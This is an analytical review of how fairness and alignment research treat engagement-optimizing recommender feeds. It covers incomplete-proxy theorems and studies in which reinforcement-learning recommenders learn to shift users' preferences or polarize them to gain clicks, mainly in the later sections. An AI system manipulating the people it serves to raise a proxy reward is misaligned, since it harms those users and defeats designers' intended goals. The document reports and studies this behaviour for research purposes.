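Some papers group users by how active they are rather than by sex or race. *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation* does this, as does *In-processing User Constrained Dominant Sets for User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023), which treats users with more interactions as more likely to be advantaged. This makes sense on a shopping site, because the system has more data on frequent customers and gives them better recommendations.

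On a video feed, however, this definition would count the woman who watches for ninety minutes as advantaged and someone who watches for ten minutes and goes to bed as disadvantaged. To make the system fairer, engineers would try to predict the light user's choices as accurately as the heavy user's, which might make the app harder to put down. This is an inference from the definition, as neither paper studies compulsive use.

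### A feed that passes every test

Suppose a platform replaces a calm feed with a gripping one. Each feed shows one video by a newcomer and one by an established creator, and each gets the top position half the time. Users finish half of the calm videos and nine in ten of the gripping ones, whoever made them, and the platform uses these rates to measure both relevance and recommendation quality. Women and men respond identically. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' example, each user gets a utility of 10 when moreishness is zero and 1 when it is 0.9.

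| Measure | Calm feed | Gripping feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average exposure, newcomers / established creators | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.82 |
| Exposure divided by relevance, newcomers / established creators | 1.63 / 1.63 | 0.91 / 0.91 |
| Recommendation quality, women / men | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.9 |
| Utility, women / men | 10 / 10 | 1 / 1 |

Both feeds pass every test because the two groups always have equal scores. The click rule gives the same result, and the platform is fair to both sides of the market. But every user has lost nine-tenths of the benefit, while measured quality has risen from 0.5 to 0.9.

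Even comparing the users' true utility would show no gap, as the last row shows. A measure of individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly, would also fail to detect the harm, because the gripping feed harms similar people to the same degree.

Singh and Joachims' algorithm could avoid this result, because it maximizes usefulness to the user subject to the fairness rule. If its relevance scores reflected what each video was worth to her, it would choose the calm feed. But relevance scores usually come from behaviour, so they have the same weakness as other engagement data.

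### What fairness researchers have published

*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence of the field's early priorities. It reviewed the papers published from 2018 to 2021 at FAccT, the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Fairness was a topic in 69 percent of the papers, and long-term impact was a topic in 17 percent. Most of the fairness papers dealt with unequal outcomes between social groups.

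Laufer and colleagues also emailed 918 people connected with the conference, and only 60 replied. Respondents thought the conference's research had had more impact on criminal justice, hiring and healthcare than on social media. When asked which other values the conference should address, they suggested values including agency, care and harm prevention, all three of which a compulsive feed threatens.

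*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), a later review that covers more of computer science, collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 papers, most of them published between 2017 and 2023. Fairness accounted for 46 percent of the measures, while seven other principles, including autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm, together accounted for about 10 percent. Of the fairness measures, 87.5 percent assessed a model or its output, and so did not measure effects on users such as lost sleep.

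Research on recommenders has a similar emphasis. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Recommender Systems*, analysed 157 papers and found that most of them proposed or tested algorithms and that group fairness was more common than individual fairness. Experiments on existing data, without human participants, were by far the most common method. They discuss platforms that maximize engagement, but as possibly unfair to less popular artists, whom such platforms may recommend less. Their search left out papers that never mentioned fairness, so it would have missed work on compulsive use that described the problem in other terms.

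These reviews do not explain why feeds received so little attention. One plausible reason, inferred from the field's methods, is the data researchers had. The three public datasets that FAccT papers used most concern income, reoffending and credit. Each lists a personal trait such as sex alongside an outcome, so researchers can directly calculate gaps between groups. A platform's logs record clicks and watch time, but they may not record users' sex or race, and they do not record whether users regret what they clicked or watched.

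### An alternative to engagement from a fairness conference

Milli and colleagues presented *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* at FAccT in 2021, two years before the audit of Twitter's feed described earlier. Its criticism of engagement came from within mainstream fairness research, as one of its three authors, Moritz Hardt, had also co-written the most cited paper in the conference's cluster of work on fairness and machine learning.

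"From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value" treats value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each recommendation and estimates it from what users do. The method needs an "anchor", one action whose relation to value the designer already knows. For Twitter's notifications, the paper uses the "See less often" button as the anchor and assumes that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

A simplified example shows how the anchor helps. Suppose users value half of all notifications and press the button on 1 percent. All the presses fall on the half they do not value, so users press the button on 2 percent of those. Now consider only the notifications that users replied to. If they pressed the button on 0.2 percent of these, then a tenth were unwanted (0.2/2), and a reply implies a 90 percent chance of value. In general:

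P(valued | action) = 1 − P(button pressed | action) / P(button pressed | not valued)

This simple version fails if people open a notification to see what it is and only then reject it. If they pressed the button on 3 percent of the notifications they clicked, the formula would give a probability of −50 percent. Milli and colleagues ran into this problem on Twitter, where the simple model produced negative probabilities for almost every action. They solved it with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events affect which others. In their network, the chance of a button press can depend on whether the user has already clicked on or opened the notification.

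They fitted the model to three days of data, and Twitter's users numbered in the millions. The table shows some of the results.

| What the user did | Estimated probability that she valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Turned notifications off | 0 |
| Clicked on it inside the app | 0.65 |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 0.69 |
| Spent a long time in the app afterwards | 0.72 |
| Watched a video | 0.77 |
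| Followed a link | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.93 |

These estimates remove the need to decide how many clicks a reply is worth, a decision the designers of X's ranking do make. The model can also learn from combinations of actions. For example, a long stay in the app implies a 91 percent chance of value if the user came in through the notification, but only 64 percent if she clicked the notification while already in the app.

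The estimates depend on bold assumptions. Milli and colleagues assumed that users value half of all notifications and none of those sent at random. They checked whether the results were plausible, for example whether a reply implied more value than a click, but not whether users became better off. The model also treats a long stay as evidence of value, so if a notification drew the woman into the app at eleven and she stayed until half past twelve, her overrun would raise the notification's estimated value.

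Milli and colleagues give protected characteristics only a small role. They suggest checking that a post's estimated value does not depend on its author's sex or race, but the rest of their method concerns what recommendations are worth to users in general. So fairness researchers have not ignored this question, although the group comparisons they use most often leave it out.

### A place for wellbeing and polarization

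Shelby and colleagues provide further evidence against the charge of neglect. They reviewed 172 papers and frameworks and sorted the harms into five types. Their taxonomy includes interpersonal harms and harms to social systems, as well as allocative, representational and quality-of-service harms.

Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy of harms includes all three that critics attribute to engagement ranking: loss of agency, reduced health and wellbeing, and polarization. It classes the first two as interpersonal harms and mentions systems that exploit users' behaviour as one cause. It classes polarization as a harm to social systems. Such harms often affect people indirectly and need not come from a single incident. The taxonomy draws partly on the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha's work on societal harm.

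The older categories still had a more settled vocabulary. Before Shelby and colleagues grouped the terms, researchers had described allocative harms in 11 ways, interpersonal harms in 66 and harms to social systems in 68. These figures count descriptions, not papers, so they do not show how much attention each type received. They suggest that researchers were writing about wellbeing and social harm without agreeing on what to call them. Polarization gets only a brief mention, and much of the discussion of social systems concerns inequality.

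A taxonomy can prompt a company to consider a harm, but someone still has to measure it. Rismani and colleagues used the same five types to classify existing measures and found that many had little connection to the harm people experience. Few of the measures came with guidance on how bad a score must be before a company should act.

### Wellbeing in recent recommender research

Some researchers now want wellbeing to be a goal of recommendation in its own right. *The 2nd Workshop on Human-Centered Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls for a shift from optimizing engagement to benefiting people. It lists fairness and wellbeing as separate values, alongside trust, safety and transparency. One of the workshop's organizers works at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The document is a call for papers, so it shows interest in the problem but not progress on it.

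*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) keeps engagement as the main objective and treats fairness as another to balance against it. It suggests that measuring fairness over longer periods might reduce engagement less than enforcing it at every step, and that a platform that balances both objectives could retain creators and keep users satisfied.

*Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) examines how fairness interventions affect the people who receive recommendations. Systems often help little-known providers by showing users more unfamiliar items. The paper notes that researchers usually judge this practice by accuracy and exposure and pay less attention to users' experience. It finds that pushing unfamiliar items equally hard on everyone can burden some users more than others. The paper still compares users with one another, but it considers their experience as well as the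 accuracy of their recommendations.

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) goes further by criticizing the treatment of clicks as an accurate measure of satisfaction and setting out formal conditions under which a system should recommend more cautiously or not at all. The fairness measures above judge the recommendations a system makes, so they cannot show when it should stop. Stopping might be the most useful thing the app could do for the woman who meant to watch for ten minutes.

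Interventions meant to help users of an engagement-optimizing system can also backfire. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a major short-video platform, which ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use. The campaign changed the ranking of only about 0.25 percent of the videos recommended to users each day, but it caused a lasting increase in late-night and total use.

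The study attributes this to the feedback loop described earlier, in which a system learns little about videos it rarely shows. The campaign changed what people saw, and the system used their reactions to match videos to users more closely. The study measured engagement, so it leaves open whether the people who stayed up later were worse off.

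## How alignment writers adopted recommenders as an example

Alignment researchers, unlike most fairness researchers, look for systems that pursue the wrong goal, so a feed that keeps all its users up too late is an obvious example for them. Yet one of the field's most influential early papers didn't use this example, and alignment writers didn't take it up in earnest until 2019.

### A cleaning robot instead of a feed

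In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley set out five research problems in preventing accidents, meaning harm that a system's designers did not intend. They wanted to discuss practical faults in existing methods rather than superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. Their running example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot, and their discussion never mentions social media feeds or video recommendations.

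Some of the cleaning robot's failures still resemble those of recommenders. In one example, a designer notices that the robot uses more bleach when it cleans more and rewards it for using bleach, so it pours bleach down the drain. Watch time similarly tracks value to the viewer until a system starts to optimize it. Amodei and colleagues also distinguish how happy a user would be after inspecting the robot's work for hours from whether she looks happy when she walks in. A platform faces a similar choice between asking a user the next morning whether she valued what she saw and counting her clicks the night before.

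The paper's closest real example to a recommender is an advertising system. If the system shows popular adverts in larger type, people click on them more, and a brief burst of popularity can become permanent. Amodei and colleagues thought engineers could find obvious faults like this in testing, or replace the system after a temporary loss of revenue. A feed that people use compulsively is harder to catch because it tends to raise revenue.

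They also wrote that systems which only output a recommendation typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", compared with machines that control something directly, such as an industrial process. They had speech systems in mind, but the same reasoning may explain why the paper leaves out feeds, since a user can ignore what a feed suggests. This is an inference, as the paper does not discuss the omission. YouTube had been ranking videos by watch time for four years when the paper appeared.

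### A cause for effective altruists

Vendrov and Nixon published their essay in May 2019 for effective altruists, people who try to direct money and careers to wherever they will do the most good. The essay's estimate of a million lost years of healthy life, described earlier, is in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), a health economics unit equal to one year in full health. Vendrov and Nixon assumed a 1 percent loss on the time people spend on Facebook (about a billion hours a day), YouTube (more than a billion) and Netflix (140 million).

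The essay allows for an error of two orders of magnitude either way, giving a range of 10,000 to 100 million QALYs. The top figure equals all the time people spend on the platforms, so it could be right only if that time were worth nothing or if the harm extended into the rest of users' lives, as Vendrov and Nixon thought it might. They also put the chance that their wider analysis was badly wrong at about 30 percent.

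Their main argument, which did not depend on the estimate, was that work on recommenders should help with aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, because the two problems overlap. Engineers working on either one must use limited feedback to learn what people want, understand goals stated in ordinary language, and protect the system from manipulation by outsiders. Recommenders already had billions of users, so researchers could test ideas on these systems and quickly learn which ones failed.

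Vendrov and Nixon guessed that solving alignment for recommenders would solve between 1 and 10 percent of alignment for AGI, though they could imagine 0.1 percent or 90 percent. They then scored the cause on a scale used by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that had given climate change 20 and risks from AI 27. They gave the direct benefit to users 20 to 23 and the benefit to AGI alignment 23 to 26, so by their estimates the stronger reason to align recommenders was that it would help align AGI.

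Vendrov and Nixon argued that companies had not built better feeds, despite their potential value, because the research was too difficult and risky for one company to fund and competitors would share in the results. They expected heavy investment once somebody had shown that an aligned recommender was practical and profitable. This is optimistic if platforms resemble the one in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, which maximizes engagement by leaving its users barely better off. Vendrov and Nixon also warned that a company able to reduce anger in a feed could also increase it, and that people who trust their recommender might trust a more powerful AI too readily. Some readers of the essay, among them the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, doubted that recommenders had a major problem to solve.

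Other effective altruists soon argued more broadly that aligning YouTube's recommendations would help almost every other cause, because they affect so much of what people know and could promote good information about vaccines, effective charities or alternatives to meat. Measles killed about 140,000 people in 2018, so preventing a tenth of those deaths through better information would have saved 14,000 lives. The one-tenth figure is an assumption, and nobody compared the cost of such work with the cost of vaccinating more children. These writers also hoped that work on feeds would attract scientists, engineers and politicians who had no interest in futuristic robots.

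This broader case changes what alignment means. Vendrov and Nixon wanted a feed to serve the preferences its user would have with more information and more time to think. A feed that steers people away from meat instead serves somebody's view of what is good for the world, which the user may not share even on reflection.

### Feeds in *Human Compatible*

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, brought the example to general readers in 2019. In the first chapter of *Human Compatible*, he uses feeds to give readers "just an inkling of the fire we're playing with". He claims that feeds learn to change people so that their clicks become easier to predict. He says the consequences include the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO. Then he asks readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could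 do.

The experiments described earlier provide far too little evidence for consequences on that scale. Russell is more careful in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he writes that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism. He still treats content selection as perhaps the clearest example of a technology that shapes people when they should be shaping it.

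In the book, Russell uses the feed to introduce his criticism of what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. He credits the objection to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. On this view, a mistaken objective is more dangerous in a more intelligent machine, which is better at achieving it. Russell calls social media "just a foretaste" because its algorithms were fairly unintelligent.

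His remedy is to build machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. Quanta Magazine explained the idea in January 2020 with a robot deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman called Harriet. The robot estimates that the room's value to her is between −40 and +60, with an average of +10. If it books without asking, the expected value is 10. If it asks first, Harriet will refuse whenever the value is negative, so those losses become zero. If all values in the range are equally likely, asking raises the expected value to 18 (a 60 percent chance of a gain that averages 30). The robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to consult her and to let her switch it off.

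A feed built on this principle might stop after ten minutes and ask the woman who opened the app at eleven whether she wants to go on. But she could press "continue" on impulse and regret it later. Russell treats behaviour as the ultimate source of information about preferences, but engagement ranking goes wrong by inferring preferences from behaviour. He acknowledged to Quanta that people act so irrationally that it could be very hard to work out what they truly prefer, and that their preferences change. His machines would therefore need a good theory of how people fail to do what they want, and the two-selves model is only a simple beginning.

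### What happens when a proxy leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who worked at Russell's research centre in Berkeley, turned the warning about wrong objectives into a theorem. It concerns proxies that are incomplete, meaning that they name some of the things the principal values and omit others. The model has five parts:

- The state of the world is a list of *L* attributes, each of which the principal values.
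- The principal's utility, *U*, rises whenever any attribute rises.
- Resources are limited. A state *s* is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with every attribute, so the principal cannot have more of everything for ever.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The proxy depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The system changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as far as it will go.

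Their first result is that if this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it without reducing the score, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes and get a higher score.

A feed with two attributes shows what this does to utility. Let *R* be advertising revenue, which cannot be negative, and *B* user wellbeing. The principal values both equally, so *U* = *R* + *B*. The resource limit is *R*²/10 + *B* ≤ 10, so each extra unit of revenue reduces wellbeing by more than the last. The proxy is revenue alone, and the platform starts with a chronological feed that earns 2.

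| Revenue (the proxy) | Wellbeing | True utility | Wellbeing lost per extra unit of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.6 | 11.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 11.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 | 4.0 |

Optimization helps at first, because early gains in revenue reduce wellbeing only slightly. The principal's utility peaks when revenue reaches 5 and returns to its starting level when revenue reaches 8. A manager who looked only at revenue would see steady progress even while utility fell. If wellbeing cannot fall below zero, the process stops at a revenue of 10, with utility 1.6 lower than at the start. If wellbeing can keep falling, for example from boredom to distress, utility falls without limit.

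The main theorem gives a condition under which such a decline is certain. For every level of utility *u*, however low, the possible states with utility of at least *u* must form a closed and bounded (compact) set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Under this condition, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute will eventually bring utility down to *u* or lower, provided that the lower limit of an omitted attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the condition fails, a system can fully optimize some incomplete proxy without permanently lowering utility.

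The condition holds when extra amounts of an attribute become less valuable, or more costly in resources, as the attribute grows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the two in a quantity they call sensitivity:

sensitivity of attribute *i* = (∂*U*/∂*sᵢ*) / (∂*C*/∂*sᵢ*)

The sensitivity of attribute *i* is how much utility the principal gains by spending a little more of the limited resource on it. In the example, the sensitivity of revenue is 5/*R* and that of wellbeing is always 1, so spending on revenue is better until revenue reaches 5, and spending on wellbeing is better after that.

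Their own example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the highest possible utility is 20, with each attribute at 5. Maximizing a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality puts those two at 7.07 each and the other two at zero, for a utility of 14.1. In their simulation, utility rose, levelled off and then fell below its starting point, whichever two attributes the proxy included.

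### What the theorem assumes

These numbers come from invented formulas, not from any platform's data. The theorem also proves only that decline comes eventually, not whether today's feeds correspond to a revenue of 3, where more optimization would still help, or to a revenue of 8. Determining that requires evidence of the kind described earlier, which is mixed.

Whether the attributes compete for the same resources also matters. Facebook lost no activity when it stopped counting the angry-face reaction, so its old ranking had been sacrificing something valuable with no gain in activity. The model allows for such waste early on, but its pessimistic conclusion applies to a system that has already made every improvement possible without a tradeoff.

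Another assumption is that the proxy stays fixed, but companies do change theirs. YouTube replaced clicks with watch time, though watch time was also an incomplete proxy.

Russell has since added the theorem to his own argument. According to getAbstract's summary of an interview with him, he cites both social media and the mathematical result that optimizing hard for an incomplete objective pushes the ignored variables to extreme values. That result is correct within the model, but the model keeps the principal's wants fixed, so the theorem doesn't support his separate claim that feeds change what people want.

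### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two solutions. One is to make the system hold every unnamed attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the example, the feed could then raise revenue only in ways that left wellbeing at 9.6. They admit that this would be hard in practice, because engineers would have to protect many attributes that nobody has listed.

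The other is to let the principal intervene at regular intervals, to send a new proxy or switch the system off. This doesn't help if the system might destroy a great deal of wellbeing for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone reacted. The principal's only safe choice would then be to switch it off at once and gain nothing. They therefore assume an "efficient" system, which reduces an attribute left out of the proxy only when that helps increase the proxy.

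With an efficient system, the principal can do well by using as her proxy the attributes with the highest sensitivity at the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small improvements in such a proxy also improve true utility. The principal must revise the proxy before the system moves too far, so she has to act more often if the system changes the world faster. In the two-attribute feed, she would start with revenue as the proxy and stop when it reached 5. If she didn't notice until revenue reached 8, she could switch the proxy to wellbeing for a while, and each unit of revenue she gave up would at first restore 1.6 units of wellbeing.

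Combining the two remedies gives a stronger result. At each step, the principal names the most and least sensitive attributes and the system holds the rest constant, which eventually leads to the best possible state. In Imbue's podcast interview *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, Hadfield-Menell explained that a proxy used this way only has to supply "local directions of improvement", not define what people want in the long run.

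This approach is attractive because it requires much less of designers than writing a complete list of human values. But they still have to know when wellbeing has become more important than revenue, and the paper describes community wellbeing as extremely hard to measure. The principal must also care about wellbeing. A company that values only revenue already has a complete proxy, and it would consider the outcome in the last row of the table a success.

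### A programme for aligning recommenders

While Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked on the theory, others were asking what platforms could do. Stray's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* (April 2020) argued that optimizing the wrong metric can cause a lot of harm, and gave engagement on social media as an example. He wrote it for Partnership on AI, whose funders included Facebook and Google. That September, Partnership on AI brought together 40 researchers, product managers, journalists and others to discuss what recommenders should aim for.

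The two lines of work were combined the following year in *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov, Nixon, Steven Adler and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which proposed that recommender designers learn from alignment research. Earlier versions left out Vendrov's and Nixon's names because their employer decided to withhold them. The paper aims to align recommendations with the goals of users, designers and society as a whole, while the 2019 essay focused on users. This wider aim means that somebody has to settle conflicts between the three.

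Companies were already changing their systems to serve values other than engagement, and Stray and colleagues found that they tended to follow the same steps. With clickbait, designers first noticed the problem and named it. They then found a way to detect it, at first with simple signals such as how quickly people returned from an article, and later with software trained on examples that people had labelled as clickbait. Finally, they adjusted the ranking, for instance by moving clickbait down or by launching only those changes that reduced it. Companies handled other values similarly. Spotify, for example, counted a playlist as fair if it included artists at different levels of popularity, which gave it a way to detect fairness and adjust for it.

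Stray and colleagues mainly criticize this process for starting only after a problem has spread. It can also replace one problem with another that is harder to measure. For example, a company that switches from optimizing clicks to optimizing time in the app reduces clickbait but perhaps increases addiction. Designers are also most likely to notice whatever bothers them and their friends. Stray and colleagues describe Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" as an explicit proxy for wellbeing and note that the company had published nothing about the results. Within months, the leaked documents described earlier revealed some of those results.

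To get ahead of such problems, the paper recommends four lines of work:

- **Better measures.** Platforms could borrow the surveys that governments use to track wellbeing, which combine how people feel with facts about their lives.
- **Participation.** The people a system affects could help design it. The paper's model is a food charity whose drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own priorities. The models then voted on how to allocate deliveries, and the resulting system distributed food better and struck people as fairer.
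- **Interactive learning.** Users could correct the system as they go. Software would treat any metric as a clue to what people want, which it might have misread, rather than as the goal itself.
- **Considered judgments.** Once a month, a platform could show a user what she had watched, give her time to think about it and ask how well it matched her goals.

The monthly review suits the woman who watches until half past twelve, because she would answer the question when no video is playing. Vendrov and Nixon had suggested something similar in 2019. But the review would take some effort from users, and people who skip it would still have their clicks interpreted for them. The paper did not test any of the four proposals.

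Stray developed the programme further at Russell's centre in Berkeley, where he led the 2022 review cited above. The review catalogued the values that matter for recommenders and the ways to measure and design for them. He later helped run the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which relied on researchers' judgment of which posts were good for people, so it tested a better-chosen proxy more than a system that learns values from its users.

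### Why the example was useful, and where it is now

Before feeds, writers explained wrong objectives with King Midas, the cleaning robot and a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2003 he imagined a superintelligent machine that was told to make paper clips and turned the world into a paper clip factory. Critics could dismiss such stories as remote, but feeds were already running, billions of people used them, and many had spent longer on them than they intended. The argument also didn't require superintelligence, because a system that only predicts clicks can pursue a bad objective very effectively. Quanta contrasted YouTube with the paper clip machine and wrote that misaligned AI had become a problem "far sooner than expected".

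The example was persuasive partly because of claims about harm that have not held up well. Quanta reported that YouTube's algorithm had been helping to radicalize people, but the studies described earlier gave that claim little support. Feeds also illustrate only part of what worries alignment researchers. Russell fears machines that resist being switched off, whereas a company can switch off its ranking at any time, though financial reasons usually stop it from doing so.

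By 2025 the heads of AI laboratories were using the example themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called algorithmic feeds "the first at-scale misaligned AIs". He returned to them in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* as an example of systems that serve people's short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. He also writes there that humanity is close to building superintelligence. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Altman is trying to reassure readers that all will be well when, by default, it won't be.

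Laboratories now also use the comparison as a standard for their own products. A chatbot that flatters people so that they come back resembles a feed that optimizes for return visits. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution describes how its Claude models should behave. In it, the company cites media optimized for engagement as technology that can fail people's long-term interests, and says it does not want Claude to be like that. Outsiders could judge whether Anthropic is following this stated intention only if they knew what it measures and rewards in training.

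Researchers still build on the 2021 programme. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which proposes aligning AI systems and institutions together, cites it alongside economists' work on addiction and on choices that people later regret. Institutions matter for feeds because a better objective is of little use if the company has no reason to adopt it. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (2026) also cites the programme, along with research on diversity in news recommendations. Alignment writers took the feed as an example, and people who build recommenders now use the word "alignment" for making feeds serve chosen values.

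## Whether recommenders learn to change their users

An incomplete proxy can do damage even if what users want never changes. Russell goes further in *Human Compatible*, arguing that a feed algorithm rewarded for clicks does best by changing "the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", and that people with extreme political views are easier to predict.

An induced preference shift is a change in what a user wants that the recommender's own choices bring about. Some shifts of this kind are harmless, as when a cookery video gets somebody interested in baking. Russell's claim concerns the cause: the system makes certain recommendations because changing people brings in more clicks later. For that to happen, four things must be true:

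- The system takes account of later clicks as well as the next one.
- Its recommendations can change what people want.
- People click more once they have changed.
- Training finds this strategy among all the other ways of getting clicks.

### Short and long horizons

Suppose a left-leaning reader clicks on 40 percent of the left-wing articles she sees and 10 percent of the right-wing ones. Each right-wing article also irritates her, which multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing articles by 1.08. A system that maximizes the next click will always show her a left-wing article. Over 30 recommendations, the expected total is 12 clicks.

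A system that maximizes total clicks can do better by annoying her first. Eight right-wing articles bring in only 0.8 clicks, but they raise her chance of clicking on a left-wing article to 74 percent. The remaining 22 recommendations then bring in about 16 clicks, for a total of 17.

Engineers set how much later rewards count with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1:

total reward = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

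Here r₀ is the reward from the next recommendation, r₁ the reward from the one after it, and so on. Showing the first right-wing article reduces expected clicks by 0.3 now and adds 0.032 to the expected clicks from each later left-wing recommendation. In a long series, it is worth showing only if γ is above about 0.9. If γ is 0, the system is myopic, meaning that only the next reward counts, so it has no direct incentive to change anyone.

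A myopic system can still change people by accident. If angry posts get clicks, it will show them even if they also make readers angrier. But it would choose the same posts if they had no lasting effect on readers.

The weighted sum that ranks X's feed is close to myopic, because it adds up predicted responses to a single post. Some other recommenders take account of later clicks because they use reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training that can maximize reward over many steps. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites work by YouTube, Meta and others in which reinforcement learning significantly improved performance.

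### How a long horizon can return unnoticed

Making each system myopic may not be enough if engineers then choose between systems by their results. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with a simulated game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but costs a full point in the next. A program that always cooperates therefore averages 0 points per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5, but a myopic learner should defect.

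With ordinary training, the learners almost never cooperated. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this addition, the learners often cooperated. Each one still learned only from its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate improved their own next rounds, which made them more likely to survive selection.

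A company selects in a similar way when it tests ranking changes for weeks and keeps the ones that increase return visits. This comparison is an inference, and the company's selection is much weaker because the company uses each test to decide on only one change.

Even without selection, a discount factor of 0 did not guarantee myopic behaviour. Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. Because it usually repeated its previous move, it tended to cooperate in rounds where its previous cooperation had already raised the reward, and it credited the gain to the current move.

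The same paper includes a toy news recommender in which showing a topic at the top of the page increases a user's interest in it, and users who dislike the top article visit less often. Population-based training made the recommender better at predicting clicks, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The audience usually shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. A recommender can therefore end up with a predictable audience by driving other users away, without changing anyone's interests.

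Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that if one learner's actions led to higher rewards later, a different learner would receive them. This largely restored myopic behaviour in the simple game but did not work well in the news recommender.

### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) formally define Russell's worry. User tampering is "learnable" if a system could earn more reward by influencing the user's opinions. A system "exploits" it if some of its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced if recommendations didn't affect opinions. A feed that shows extreme posts only because people already click on them meets neither condition.

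Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation resembles the example of the irritated reader. A program trained by Q-learning recommends 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Articles from the opposing side make partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a probability of 75 percent. They based this rule, in simplified form, on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization.

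With left-wing users, the trained program spent roughly the first quarter of the session trying out left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter and mostly left-wing ones in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists could not be polarized in this simulation, and the program showed them what they already liked. It went through the same three phases with four types of user that were not in its training.

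A much cruder program did about as well. It picked sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stuck with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly led to tampering when a safer policy did nearly as well. But the comparison also suggests that a platform could give up deliberate tampering and perform almost as well, at least in this small simulation.

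The simulation uses simple Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, whereas the deep-learning versions used on large platforms might settle on a worse one. The result is therefore better evidence of which policy is best in the simulation than of what training would find on a real platform, with millions of posts and noisy data.

### Predicting and penalizing the shifts

Carroll and colleagues propose that platforms check whether a new ranking would shift users' preferences before launching it. The platform would first train a model on records of what users saw and chose, to learn how their preferences change. It would then run the new ranking on simulated users and compare their resulting preferences with two benchmarks: their initial preferences and those they would have developed with a random feed. The paper calls the shifts that occur with a random feed "natural".

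Both benchmarks are crude. The first penalizes a feed that helps someone discover a new interest. The second uses a random feed, which is an odd standard for how people would develop on their own. Carroll and colleagues intend the benchmarks only to flag rankings that need a closer look.

A simulation tested the idea on users who gradually adopt preferences they expect the feed to satisfy. Users with particular preferences choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them, which builds Russell's point about predictability into the simulation. The table shows how valuable the chosen items were to users, judged by three sets of preferences.

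| Recommender | By current preferences | By original preferences | By "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but it led users to choose things they would originally have seen no value in. The myopic recommender, which optimized over a short horizon, pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly.

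The penalty kept users much closer to both benchmarks. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss in engagement as slight, although engagement fell 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28. That is only about 8 percent below the myopic recommender. The penalty also worked when the system trained on a model learned from past choices, without access to users' true preferences.

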